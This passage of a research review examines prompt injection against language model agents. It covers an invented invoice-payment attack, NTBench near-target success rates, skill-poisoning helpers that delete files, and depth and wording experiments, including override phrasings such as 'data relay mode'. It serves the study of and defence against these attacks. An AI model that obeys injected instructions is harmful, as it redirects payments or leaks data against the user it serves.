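# Plan commitment, task pressure and the manipulation of language model agents

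## How agents follow plans, and what manipulating one means

A language model agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, calling a tool (a program such as a web browser, a file editor or a bank's payment service) and reading the result. People use agents to write software, compare prices, sort email and pay bills. Most of these jobs involve reading text by strangers, some of whom may write it to make the agent do something its user never asked for. An agent that is well into a plan, or struggling to finish one, might be easier to divert in this way, or it might be harder, since a firm plan could keep it on its task. Experiments can settle this, but only if researchers choose carefully what to compare.

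### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, adds the user's request to a prompt that already holds general instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, often after some reasoning. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the reasoning, the call and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model answers without calling a tool, which ends the task. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the same loop and stopping rule to control robots.

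The growing record of reasoning, actions and results is the agent's trajectory. Codex sends each request afresh, with no reliance on a conversation stored at the other end, so the model's working knowledge of the task so far is whatever the text contains. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The model therefore produces step 40 from the user's request plus the 39 steps before it. The formal account in *BACAM* (2026) can be written as a single product of probabilities:

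$$P(r_i, a_i, o_{i+1} \mid h_i) = P_{\text{model}}(r_i \mid h_i) \times P_{\text{model}}(a_i \mid h_i, r_i) \times P_{\text{env}}(o_{i+1} \mid h_i, a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the history up to step $i$, and the subscripts show whether a probability comes from the model or from the environment. The model samples its reasoning $r_i$ given the history, then samples an action $a_i$ given the history and that reasoning, and the environment returns a new observation $o_{i+1}$. An early step affects later ones because it stays in the history as text and because it changes the environment, which changes what later tool calls return. If an agent deletes a file at step 5, the file is missing at step 9 whatever the text contains.

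A plan is also just text. Codex has a built-in tool for writing and updating a task plan, and once the model has used it, the plan stays in the prompt. Nothing in the loop forces the model to follow the plan, but every later step depends on text that includes it. Reasoning can affect later steps in the same way if the harness returns it to the model. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the model's complete output from each turn, including its reasoning, becomes context for the next.

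Caching and compaction both qualify the claim that an agent rereads everything. Providers cache the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, which saves money, but the next step still depends on the same text. Compaction makes a bigger difference because it changes the text. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote a summary to replace the conversation, so the user's exact words survived only if the summary included them.

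### Who may give an agent instructions

A language model receives all of this as one stream of text, which developers divide into roles such as user and tool (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). The roles carry different authority. Under the instruction hierarchy, system instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything in third-party content.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a finer ranking: OpenAI's fixed rules, then system messages, developers' messages, users' messages and default guidelines. At the bottom, with no authority at all, are tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages. (OpenAI issued a new version in October 2026 with an updated chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two and found them similar in philosophy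 and practice.)

Untrusted content is text the agent reads while working, such as web pages, emails and files, whose authors have no authority over it. An agent can't ignore all such text, because it often needs the information inside. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that untrusted content may supply facts and even guidance for the task, but can't by itself authorise a departure from what the user asked. This distinction is less clear when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in untrusted content. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, where an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask, even though the user did say to follow the page.

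Prompt injection means placing instructions in untrusted content so that an agent follows them instead of, or in addition to, its user's request. Some researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection to distinguish it from direct injection, in which a hostile user types the malicious instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes an indirect attacker who doesn't need to interact with the agent. The agent encounters the text during a legitimate task, and the victim is normally the person it is working for.

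A jailbreak, by contrast, gets a model to give its user something its developers trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", has complained that people use it when they mean jailbreaking. On Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection requires somebody to have combined trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak attacks the model's own safety filters. The difference matters for agents because an injected instruction, such as one to make a bank transfer, can be innocuous in itself, so safety filters won't block it.

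Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack works. This rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. ASR@3 counts a case if any of three attempts succeeds, and ASR@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt worked with probability 0.2, independently of the others, ASR@1 would be 20% and ASR@3 would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Comparing one study's ASR@3 with another's ASR@1 would therefore be misleading.

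The definition of a successful attack also varies. When the attacker wants a particular tool call, Gong and colleagues count a success if the agent calls that tool with the same key details, whether or not the intended damage would follow. They exclude any deviation that also occurs in a run with no attack, since a model can make mistakes such as picking the wrong date without being attacked.

### Plan commitment and task pressure

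Plan commitment is the tendency of an agent's earlier steps or stated plan to shape its later choices more than the user's request and the facts justify. Earlier steps should often shape later ones, so the definition covers only unjustified influence. An agent that has booked a flight for Tuesday should look for a hotel for Tuesday. It would show plan commitment if it booked the hotel because the plan lists it, even after the user has said the trip is off. Under OpenAI's 2025 ranking, a plan the model wrote earlier does not give it permission for later actions.

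An effect counts as commitment only if it depends on the earlier steps being the agent's own. The effects of a long context can easily be mistaken for commitment. Late in a task, the model may lose track of the user's request because pages of tool output have followed it, but the same could happen if those pages were unrelated text. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) make a related distinction between a model that forgets a rule in a long context and one that acknowledges the rule in its reasoning and then argues for an exception.

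Proper persistence can also look like commitment to a plan. An agent that gave up at the first failed search would be useless. OpenAI addresses this with an agreed scope of autonomy, which settles which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The user wants the agent to work hard inside that scope, and the agent should report back if it can't finish the task there. An observer can't tell whether an agent is following the plan or the user's goal while both lead to the same actions, so any test of commitment needs a point where sticking to the plan fails the user.

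Task pressure refers to conditions that make a task harder to finish by permitted means or make the consequences of failure worse. Jiang and Tang sort its sources into scarce resources (too little time or money, or too few steps), friction in the environment (tools that keep failing, rigid rules that block timely action) and users who plead, threaten or stress the stakes. They treat pressure as a feature of the situation, not a psychological state of the model. Commitment is likewise best understood as a pattern of behaviour, without assuming anything about feelings.

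Task pressure differs from an attacker's persuasion, but the two are hard to separate because both can be applied through words. A user may plead, for example, and Jiang and Tang acknowledge that the urgency in their own experiments reaches the model as text. A workable test is who wrote the words. "The supplier stops deliveries at noon" is task pressure if the user writes it in the request, but part of the attack if an attacker writes it into a document to hurry the agent.

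### One invoice, four versions

Suppose a firm's bookkeeper tells an agent to pay the latest invoice from Brightwell Paper, using the account on file. The sum is £480 and the account on file ends in 1220. The agent can read email, look up orders and suppliers, manage the bank account and write to the ledger. An attacker has managed to add one line to the invoice. (The firm, the supplier and the attack are all invented.)

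| Version | What the added line asks for | When the agent reads it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change the password on the firm's bank account | At its first step | None |
| 2 | Pay the £480 to an account ending in 7731 | At its first step | None |
| 3 | Same as version 2 | After fifteen steps: it has found the order, confirmed delivery, written a plan and drafted the ledger entry | None |
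| 4 | Same as version 2 | Same as version 3 | The bookkeeper's request adds that Brightwell will cancel the next delivery unless the money goes out by noon |

The right behaviour is the same in every version. The agent should pay the account ending in 1220, or stop and ask.

Version 1 is unrelated to paying an invoice. Version 2 is a near-target injection, one whose desired outcome closely resembles correct completion of the task but is wrong or harmful in one respect. Invoices normally carry account numbers, so the line can pass for information. If the agent obeys, the payment goes through, the ledger balances and the bookkeeper sees a paid bill. Gong and colleagues use a similar case in their tests, where the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0 to a given account. The unrelated injection asks for a new password, and the near-target ones ask to move the payment by a day or raise it to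 51.0.

If plans and pressure make agents easier to steer, we would expect the attack to succeed more often with each version. That expectation contains three separate claims, and a steady rise from version 1 to version 4 would not establish any of them, because neighbouring versions differ in more than one way.

### Three claims and how to test them

FIT is the claim that agents follow injected instructions more often when the instructions suit the task. Comparing version 1 with version 2 is a weak test of this, because a password change uses a different tool, does a different kind of damage and may look like a textbook attack. A better control would ask for a *separate* transfer of £480 to the account ending in 7731, as a gift to some staff fund. This would change only the link to the user's task and keep the tool, the sum, the recipient and the firm's loss the same. The rest of the task,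 the injected line's place in the document, the force of its wording and the number of attempts should also match. Gong and colleagues hold the task, the position and the number of attempts fixed. FIT is right if, over many tasks, agents follow the fitting instruction more often than the control, after subtracting errors that occur without any attack. FIT could be fully true of an agent on its first step, because it doesn't depend on the agent's history.

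COMMITMENT is the claim that the agent's own earlier steps add to this. Version 3 adds those steps to version 2, but it is also longer, puts the request further back and includes more facts. To isolate the effect of the steps, an experimenter would keep the facts, length and state of the ledger the same, and present the preparation as the agent's own actions in one run and as a colleague's report in the other. This is practical because developers can give a model messages that are marked as its own but that it never wrote, a technique known as conditioning on a history. The histories should come from real runs of the same model, or the test may only measure its reaction to an odd script. A further run, with equally long but unrelated work by the agent, would show how much of the effect comes from length alone. The cause also matters for remedies, because restating the user's request just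 before the payment ought to help if the distance from the request is the problem, but might help less if the agent's own steps are.

Each of these runs should also include an unrelated injection, such as the gift request. If fifteen steps of preparation raised its success rate as much as that of the changed account number, the agent would have become less careful in general, and its progress on this task would explain little of the increase.

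Plan commitment could also make an agent harder to manipulate. Holding to a plan that reads "pay the account ending in 1220" protects the firm, while holding to one that reads "pay as the invoice directs" helps the attacker. A fair test would include both plans and allow for the possibility that plan commitment is real and strong but COMMITMENT, as a claim about vulnerability, is false.

PRESSURE is the claim that difficulty in finishing the task makes an injection still more effective. The basic comparison keeps the trajectory, the rules and the added line identical, but replaces the noon deadline with an equally long remark without urgency, such as that payment is due at the end of the month. Jiang and Tang make this type of comparison by putting an agent in the same deadlock, with no permitted way to reach its goal, with and without urgency cues, but their agents face no attacker. Showing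 that pressure makes an injection more effective requires four conditions, with and without the deadline and, in each case, with and without the added line. Otherwise, an agent that makes more mistakes of all kinds when hurried would look like one that is easier to manipulate.

In version 4, paying the account ending in 1220 takes no longer than paying the one ending in 7731, so the deadline gives the agent no reason to prefer the attacker's number. At most, it discourages the agent from checking the number or waiting for the bookkeeper to reply. But if the supplier database also keeps timing out, the number in the invoice is the only one the agent has, and obeying the attacker is the only way to finish by noon. Time pressure and obstacles could have quite different effects, so a test of PRESSURE should vary them separately.

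## Injected instructions that fit the task

The main evidence for FIT, the claim that injected instructions work better when they fit the task, is NTBench (the Near-Target Benchmark), which Gong and colleagues released in October 2026. All seven models they tested followed near-target injections more often than unrelated ones, usually by a wide margin. But the near-target attacks also had different aims from the unrelated ones, so fit may not explain the whole gap. Smaller experiments that kept the attacker's aim fixed also support FIT, though they used models from 2025 or earlier.

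### Building a near target

NTBench takes tasks from existing benchmarks and assigns each a correct outcome. For language tasks, such as answering a question from a document, this is a reference model's answer to the clean document. For agent tasks, it is the next step in the source benchmark's solution after the agent reads the attacker's text. A language model then receives the task, the context and the correct outcome, and proposes several attacks, each pairing a wrong outcome with an instruction meant to cause it. The model is prompted to choose wrong outcomes that keep as much of the correct one as possible while changing something that matters.

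The benchmark has two tracks. In the incorrect track, the target outcome contains an error, judged against the user's request and the original information. In the harmful track, the target outcome would leave somebody materially worse off, for instance by costing them money or exposing protected data. The criteria for harm draw on OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies. An outcome can be both incorrect and harmful, so adding the two success rates would count some failures twice.

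In the earlier banking example, the user wants the recurring payment to match what they usually pay for Spotify. The agent looks up that amount in recent transactions, one of which has the attacker's text in its subject line. The incorrect target is to move the payment of 50.0 from 1 April to 2 April, and the harmful target is to raise it to 51.0. Few people would notice either change on a bank statement, and the overpayment would recur with each payment.

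Some changed answers are still correct, so Gong and colleagues filter the candidate targets. On language tasks, a judge model removes paraphrases and other acceptable answers. For incorrect targets on agent tasks, a rule removes any step that appears later in the correct solution. A separate model, told to follow the injected instruction, must also be able to produce the intended step. Three experts then checked 600 of the remaining targets. By majority vote, they accepted 91% of the incorrect and 87% of the harmful targets on language tasks, and 98% and 92% on agent tasks. Some invalid targets remain, especially among the harmful ones on language tasks, but far too few to explain the results.

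### What the seven models did

The agent tasks come from AgentDojo (banking, Slack, travel and office work) and AgentDyn (shopping, GitHub and daily life), two benchmarks of simulated workplaces and services. For each test case, Gong and colleagues tried three incorrect near targets, three harmful ones and three unrelated attacks. They fixed all nine in advance and used the same ones on every model, so no attack was tuned to a particular model. Each attack was a single plain instruction with no jailbreak wording. Each cell of the table gives ASR@3 in per cent for the unrelated, incorrect and harmful attacks, in that order.

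| Model | Language tasks | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 / 36.7 / 18.4 | 1.6 / 21.5 / 5.2 | 6.3 / 31.6 / 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 / 33.0 / 13.9 | 2.3 / 32.4 / 5.7 | 2.1 / 32.0 / 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 / 9.6 / 4.3 | 1.5 / 10.9 / 4.1 | 1.0 / 16.8 / 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 / 19.2 / 4.1 | 1.5 / 7.5 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 16.5 / 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 / 35.7 / 12.7 | 4.4 / 27.6 / 12.8 | 0.0 / 41.0 / 17.2 |
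| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 / 51.3 / 32.8 | 5.9 / 32.2 / 8.3 | 1.0 / 43.4 / 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 / 36.2 / 14.5 | 1.5 / 16.4 / 8.3 | 0.0 / 35.3 / 11.8 |

On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is 2.3% with unrelated targets, 5.7% with harmful ones and 32.4% with incorrect ones. For Claude Opus 5, the rates are 1.5%, 2.8% and 7.5%. Even Meta-SecAlign, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, lets through 36.7% of attacks with incorrect near targets on language tasks, compared with 3.2% of unrelated attacks. Testing it only with unrelated attacks would have made the problem seem nearly solved.

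On language tasks, a single incorrect near-target attempt succeeds more often than three unrelated attempts combined for every model (15.9% against 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol), so the extra attempts don't explain the difference. Across the ten language datasets, incorrect targets succeed more often than unrelated ones in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, and harmful targets do so in 63, with two ties.

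Some of the smaller differences are based on very few cases. The percentages for AgentDojo are consistent with roughly 140 test positions per model. If so, Claude Opus 5's rise from 1.5% to 2.8% on harmful targets is from about two successes to about four, which could easily be chance.

Excluding errors that a model also makes without an attack matters most for near targets, because a model may well pick the wrong date on its own but will hardly ever change a password. Gong and colleagues base the exclusion on a single clean run of each case, which can miss a mistake that a model makes only occasionally. Most of the models ran at temperature 0, which makes their output nearly repeatable, but Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 don't allow that setting. Occasional mistakes may therefore have slightly raised the near-target rates of those two models, but they can't plausibly explain rises of 15 or 30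 points.

### What changes along with the fit

The attacker's aim is the biggest confound, as it was with the first two versions of the Brightwell invoice. A thief would much prefer a new password to a payment delayed by a day. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether near targets would help an attacker with a fixed objective. Their results show that a model can resist one set of outcomes and still be vulnerable to others, but not that an attacker who wants the password gets closer to it by writing something that fits the task.

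On agent tasks, the two kinds of attack also have different success criteria. A near-target attack succeeds if the agent makes the matching tool call. An unrelated attack succeeds only if the resulting state of the simulated environment meets the source benchmark's own criteria. An agent that tries to obey an unrelated instruction but fails to carry it out might therefore count as having resisted, which could widen the gap on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On language tasks, a judge model scores both kinds of attack from the response, and the gap is just as large.

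The unrelated attacks on language tasks fit especially badly because Gong and colleagues drew them at random from a pool of 1,700 injections in *PIArena*. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each injection for this evaluation platform to suit a particular document. In one mismatched example, the user asks about the adrenal gland and the injected text sends them to a login page whose address suggests basketball. When Geng and colleagues used matching injections, with aims such as phishing and advertising, the attacks worked in 70% of cases on GPT-5 and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one question-answering dataset. Those models are older and the set-up was different, so the figures aren't comparable with NTBench's, but they suggest that an attack with an aim unrelated to the user's task can succeed fairly often if its wording suits the document.

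Reasoning was off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and low for Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. More reasoning might help a model notice that 51.0 isn't what the user usually pays, but it might also lead the model to rationalize the discrepancy. NTBench doesn't compare these results with higher reasoning settings, so its absolute rates may not hold for agents that reason at length before acting.

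The attack generator also had access to the user's request, the surrounding context and the correct outcome. A real attacker who plants text in an invoice can guess that somebody will ask an agent to pay it, but usually can't know the agent's next correct step. NTBench is therefore better suited to finding weak spots than to estimating how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

### Keeping the attacker's aim fixed

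*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that does hold the attacker's goal constant. The benchmark, TRAP, tests agents on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The attacker plants persuasive text with a button or link in a place that users can edit, such as the location field of a calendar event, and succeeds if the agent clicks and lands on the attacker's site. Across 630 combinations of task and injection, the six models tested clicked in 25% of runs on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

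Korgul and colleagues tested tailoring on two tasks. They rewrote at most a fifth of each injection, replacing generic phrases with references to the user's request, and kept the button or link and its destination the same. Each version ran 210 times (35 injections on six models). Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 on the calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task.

This is the best direct evidence for FIT, because the attacker wants the same outcome in both versions, but it is limited. The effect varied widely between models. On the calendar task, the success rate rose from 9% to 43% for DeepSeek-R1 but only from 3% to 6% for GPT-5, which is one extra success in 35 runs. On the food-delivery task, GPT-5 never clicked in either version, and DeepSeek-R1 clicked slightly less often when the text was tailored. Korgul and colleagues describe the two tasks as the most vulnerable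 in the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with untailored success rates of 3% and 7% against an overall average of 25%. They also warn against generalising from so small a sample.

Other features of an injection can matter as much as how well it fits the task. In a controlled comparison on a single email task, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked injected buttons 66% of the time and injected links 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B both clicked 46% of buttons and 6% of links. Researchers who changed both the form and the fit of an attack could easily attribute the button's effect to fit.

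Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, also kept the attacker's goal fixed, and compared three kinds of instruction that fit the user's task to different degrees. The goal was to make the agent send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site. On Browser-use, an agent running on GPT-4o, an instruction unrelated to the task succeeded 19% of the time, one on the same subject as the task 31%, and one that reached the goal through a plausible intermediate step 63%. On Agent-E, which has a separate planning component, the second and third kinds succeeded 21% and 46% of the time.

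Patlan and colleagues wrote the text directly into the agent's stored memory or plan rather than on a web page. This gave the attacks an unusual advantage, because the agent had more reason to treat the text as its own. The version with an intermediate step also asked for more actions, so it differed from the others in structure as well as in fit. The modest rise from 19% to 31% is therefore the purer measure of the effect of fit.

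In the same experiments, injected instructions that suited the task succeeded 95% of the time when they told Agent-E to give a particular opinion, but only 19% of the time when they told it to give a false answer to a factual question. Instructions unconnected to the task never got it to give a false answer. Being on topic is usually not enough if the agent can see from other sources that the answer is wrong.

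### Why a near target might be easier to induce

Gong and colleagues offer a clue to the cause. They measured how likely a model would have been to write each target with no attack present. They gave Meta-SecAlign the user's task and the clean document, and compared the log-probability it assigned to the correct answer with the log-probability it assigned to the attacker's target:

$$G(a) = \ell(y_{\text{ref}} \mid \tau) - \ell(a \mid \tau)$$

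Here $\tau$ is the task with its clean document, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the correct answer, $a$ is the target and $\ell$ is the average log-probability. A large gap $G$ means the model strongly prefers the correct answer. Compared with the unrelated targets, the median gap was 53% to 74% smaller for incorrect near targets and 45% to 61% smaller for harmful ones, depending on the type of language task. Because the scale is logarithmic, halving a gap turns odds of 100 to 1 against the target into odds of 10 to 1.

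This may be because an injected instruction shifts the model from the correct answer towards the target by about the same amount whatever the target is. A shift too small to make the model abandon a question about adrenal hormones for a login page may still turn "adrenaline and noradrenaline" into "adrenaline". On this account, the model gives no more weight to the near-target instruction than to the unrelated one, but a smaller shift is enough because the model was already close to writing the wrong answer.

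The evidence for this account is indirect. The gaps come from one scoring model and only from language tasks, and Gong and colleagues don't match them case by case with the attacks that succeeded. An earlier paper from the same group, *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Liu and Wang, 2026), compared 6,133 attack targets with the correct answers using a model trained to resist injection. Targets closer in meaning to the correct answer tended to be more likely, but the correlation between distance and log-probability was −0.22, so distance accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

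A different explanation is that the model treats a fitting instruction as information, and accepts the new account number on an invoice as correct. Geng and colleagues tested an extreme version of this, in which the attacker plants false facts in a document that the model needs to answer a question. The planted text may contain no instruction. The attack succeeded 81% of the time with no defence and 58% with SecAlign++, one of the stronger defences they tried. One detector stopped nearly all the attacks, but it left the system unable to answer any questions, even when nobody was attacking.

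If this is what happens with near targets, teaching models to ignore instructions in untrusted content will have limited effect, because the model is acting on false information about the invoice rather than obeying an instruction. Only a check against another source, such as the supplier's account on file, would correct the error. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly reports that the most effective attacks outside the laboratory increasingly resemble social engineering.

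NTBench can't distinguish between these two explanations, because its near-target attacks are phrased as instructions but often concern facts the model needs. A useful experiment would present the same wrong account number once as a command and once as a plain statement. If both worked equally well, false belief would be the better explanation.

### Why harmful near targets gain less

Likelihood alone can't explain the difference between the two tracks. On language tasks, harmful targets are almost as close as incorrect ones to what the model would have written, yet they succeed far less often. For GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentDojo, where nobody measured likelihood, incorrect targets succeed 30 percentage points more often than unrelated ones, while harmful targets succeed only about 3 points more often than unrelated ones.

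Safety training is one likely reason. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, and a model may refuse to delete a repository for the same reasons whether the request comes from a user or a web page. The differences between models support this. On language tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's harmful rate is about two thirds of its incorrect rate, while Claude Opus 5's is about a fifth. Both models faced the same attacks, so the difference must come from the models.

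The way Gong and colleagues built the agent targets probably also contributes to the low rates on the harmful track. If the correct next step changes something, such as scheduling a payment, the harmful target alters one detail of that step. But many of an agent's steps only read data, and a slightly different search rarely hurts anyone, so in those cases the harmful target is a separate action that does change something. For example, one user in the benchmark wants to star a GitHub repository, and the agent is still looking up details of the user's repositories when it reads the attack. The incorrect target stars a different repository, and the harmful one deletes the repository the user wanted to star, which is far from anything the user asked for. The harmful track on agent tasks therefore partly tests targets that aren't very close to the user's request, and its low rates are weaker evidence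 against FIT than they appear.

The programming tasks suggest that how harmful a target looks affects whether models follow the instruction. When GPT-5.6 Sol summarised documents, it followed incorrect instructions in 47% of cases and harmful ones in 8%. In code completion the gap was much smaller, at 57% and 49%. In one example, the harmful target turns off a security check by default, which takes one ordinary-looking line of code. Models may resist harm when they recognise it, and a dangerous setting in a program may be harder to recognise than a dangerous claim in a summary.

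A useful comparison would include only cases in which both tracks change one detail of the same action. In the banking example, paying a day late and paying 1.0 too much are equally small edits to one tool call. If the harmful version still succeeded much less often, safety training would be the natural explanation. If the difference disappeared, the natural explanation would be the distance of the targets.

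### Irrelevance as a warning sign

An injected instruction that fits the task may also succeed because it looks less like an attack. A model that has learned what attacks usually look like can reject an instruction because it seems out of place. There is some evidence that models use such surface clues. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) reports removing a conspicuous call for attention from the start of the attacks in one set of tests for computer-use agents, because models trained for alignment had used it to recognise the text as a prompt injection.

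A showy opening can give away an injected instruction, but it has nothing to do with fit, since an attacker can drop it as easily from an unrelated instruction as from a fitting one. A study that compared crude, unrelated attacks with polished, fitting ones would therefore exaggerate the effect of fit. NTBench mostly avoids this problem by using plain instructions throughout. But an unrelated goal can also be a clue, and an attacker can remove it only by changing the goal or how it appears to relate to the task.

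An agent skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent can load for a type of job, such as producing PDFs or editing spreadsheets. In *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who can modify a skill. Earlier attacks added a harmful script and an instruction to run it. Hao and colleagues instead added a helper program that was useful for the job but also caused harm.

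They compared the two approaches on Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, which they chose because it inspected added code and rejected actions unrelated to the user's task. Over 25 tasks, the useful helper caused the intended harm within two runs in 72% of cases. An added script with instructions did so in 45% of cases, and an adapted version of another earlier method, SkillJect, did so in 13%. With the helper, the agent read the added code in 6% of runs and voiced suspicion in 6%. With each of the older methods, it did both in more than half of runs. The agent completed the user's task in at least 97% of cases under all three methods, so the user would usually have seen nothing wrong.

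In one pair of runs, the user asked for a calendar event. In the run with the older kind of attack, the agent created the event, read the added maintenance script, saw that it would delete an unrelated file and refused to run it. In the other run, the added program checked the date and time zone. The agent ran it without reading the code, and it deleted the file. In another pair, the agent rewrote some database code directly in one run and never used the attacker's script, though it voiced no suspicion. In the other run, the script was presented as a way to inspect the code first, and the agent used it. Hao and colleagues selected their ten pairs to show this contrast, so the overall rates are a better guide to how often it occurs.

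The skill study doesn't isolate the effect of fit, because the helper's harmful code was also hidden in a separate file that an agent might not open. When Hao and colleagues moved that code into the helper's main file in tests with a DeepSeek model, the share of cases with harm fell from 88% to 69% on one benchmark and from 95% to 82% on the other. Concealment clearly mattered, but most of the attacks still worked without it.

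The harm also did not fit the task; only the helper did. Deleting a stray file has nothing to do with making a calendar entry, and the agent refused when it could see that a script did this. In NTBench's near targets, by contrast, the payment of 51.0 is visible in the agent's own tool call, and the agent makes it anyway. An agent could get much better at reading code before running it and still make that payment.

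## Whether agents are easier to redirect later in a task

COMMITMENT predicts that the same injection will work better on an agent that has already done much of its task. NTBench compares different instructions, so it can't test this. Other researchers have varied when an agent encounters an injection or how long its task is, with mixed results. The best-controlled comparison found no clear effect of timing, and two others found that injections worked better early on. None of these experiments separates the effect of the agent's completed work from the effects of everything else that changes during a task.

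### Injections the agent never reached

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested 20 scenarios, each solvable with three tools, for example by finding a file, reading it and saving a note. One tool result contained an instruction from an attacker, such as to email the data to an outside address. Rashidi tested this instruction in each of the first five tool results. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's address (or other target) appeared in a call to a tool that could act on it. Against GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 60% when the instruction was in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and 0% in the fourth and fifth.

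The agent had usually finished its task before reaching the injection, so this result doesn't show that it quickly becomes harder to redirect. For example, when the user asked what meetings they had that week, the agent checked the calendar and answered without opening the contact list, which contained the second-position injection. No scenario needed a fourth or fifth tool.

| Position of the injection | Runs | Runs that read it | Successes | Success rate, all runs | Success rate, runs that read it |
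|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The overall success rate is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{read})$$

The agent read and followed the injection 60% of the time at the first position (0.90 × 0.67) and 20% of the time at the second (0.35 × 0.57). If the agent had been as likely to follow an injection after reading it at the second position as at the first, the rate would still have fallen to about 23% (0.35 × 0.67). So roughly 37 of the 40 percentage points lost between the two positions are due to the agent reading the injection less often.

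The last column also falls, but the counts are too small to be strong evidence that progress on a task protects the agent. One more success at the second position would have made the rate there 71%, higher than at the first. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference between the first and third positions. Pooling all the later positions gives 6 successes in 19, against 12 in 18 at the first, with a p-value of about 0.05. Even this second p-value overstates the evidence, because the test assumes independent runs, but the same scenarios recur at every position.

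The runs that reached later results also came from a different mix of tasks. In the four file tasks, where the agent usually needed a second tool, there were two successes at the first position, three at the second and one at the third. In one of the two third-position successes across all tasks, the agent used the tools out of order, so it hadn't done all the earlier steps. Rashidi also inferred whether the agent had read the injection from its number of tool calls. This would misclassify a run in which the agent made enough calls but skipped the relevant tool. The counts make a large increase in vulnerability unlikely for this model and these attacks, but they can't distinguish a protective effect from no effect.

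Rashidi suggests that any protective effect would come from the earlier, harmless results, which establish what the task is about and so give the attacker's text more to compete with. The agent's history would then help its user. But agents that reach a third tool may be working on tasks with more specific goals, which could make them harder to divert even at the start.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection at any position. At the first position, it answered without using any tools in 9 of 20 runs, and used a tool but didn't obey in the other 11. Only 18 of its 120 runs made more than one tool call, so the zeros at later positions are almost uninformative.

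### Wording and turn limits

The injections in the depth test mostly sounded like urgent commands, such as an announcement that the agent's previous instructions were void. Rashidi compared these with three other wordings, placing each injection at the first tool result. The commands succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, a message that put the agent into "data relay mode" in 15, a suggestion framed as helpful to the user in 11, and a plain note in 5.

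Rashidi reports no significant difference, but compared each wording only with the commands. Comparing "data relay mode" directly with the plain note gives a p-value of about 0.004, which stays below 0.05 after correcting for the six possible comparisons. Wording therefore probably matters, although there were only 20 scenarios and one template for each new style.

None of these wordings mentions work the agent has already done. An attacker could mention it by writing, for example, that the standard procedure now that the agent has retrieved the financial report is to forward it to a regulator. This would test COMMITMENT much better, because it would use the agent's progress as a reason to obey. Rashidi describes this kind of attack but didn't test it.

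Rashidi also varied the maximum number of turns. The detailed results give first-position success rates of 60%, 60% and 65% with limits of three, five and seven turns, which fits the abstract's description of the rate as stable. The table summarising the study's design instead gives 10%, 65% and 65%, which would make a short limit look like a strong defence. The 10% is almost certainly a mistake, since the text reports 12 successes in 20 runs with the three-turn limit. Raising the limit rarely made the agent work for longer, because it stopped once it had an answer, so the test can't show whether agents are easier to redirect after more work.

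### Place, reading order and distance from the next action

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted only injections that the agent read. They built 30 longer tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, and put identical instructions in different places. In one coding test, the injected instruction was to list every file and save the list for later collection. GPT-5.4 followed it 86% of the time when it was in the project's README file, 61% in a to-do file, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file.

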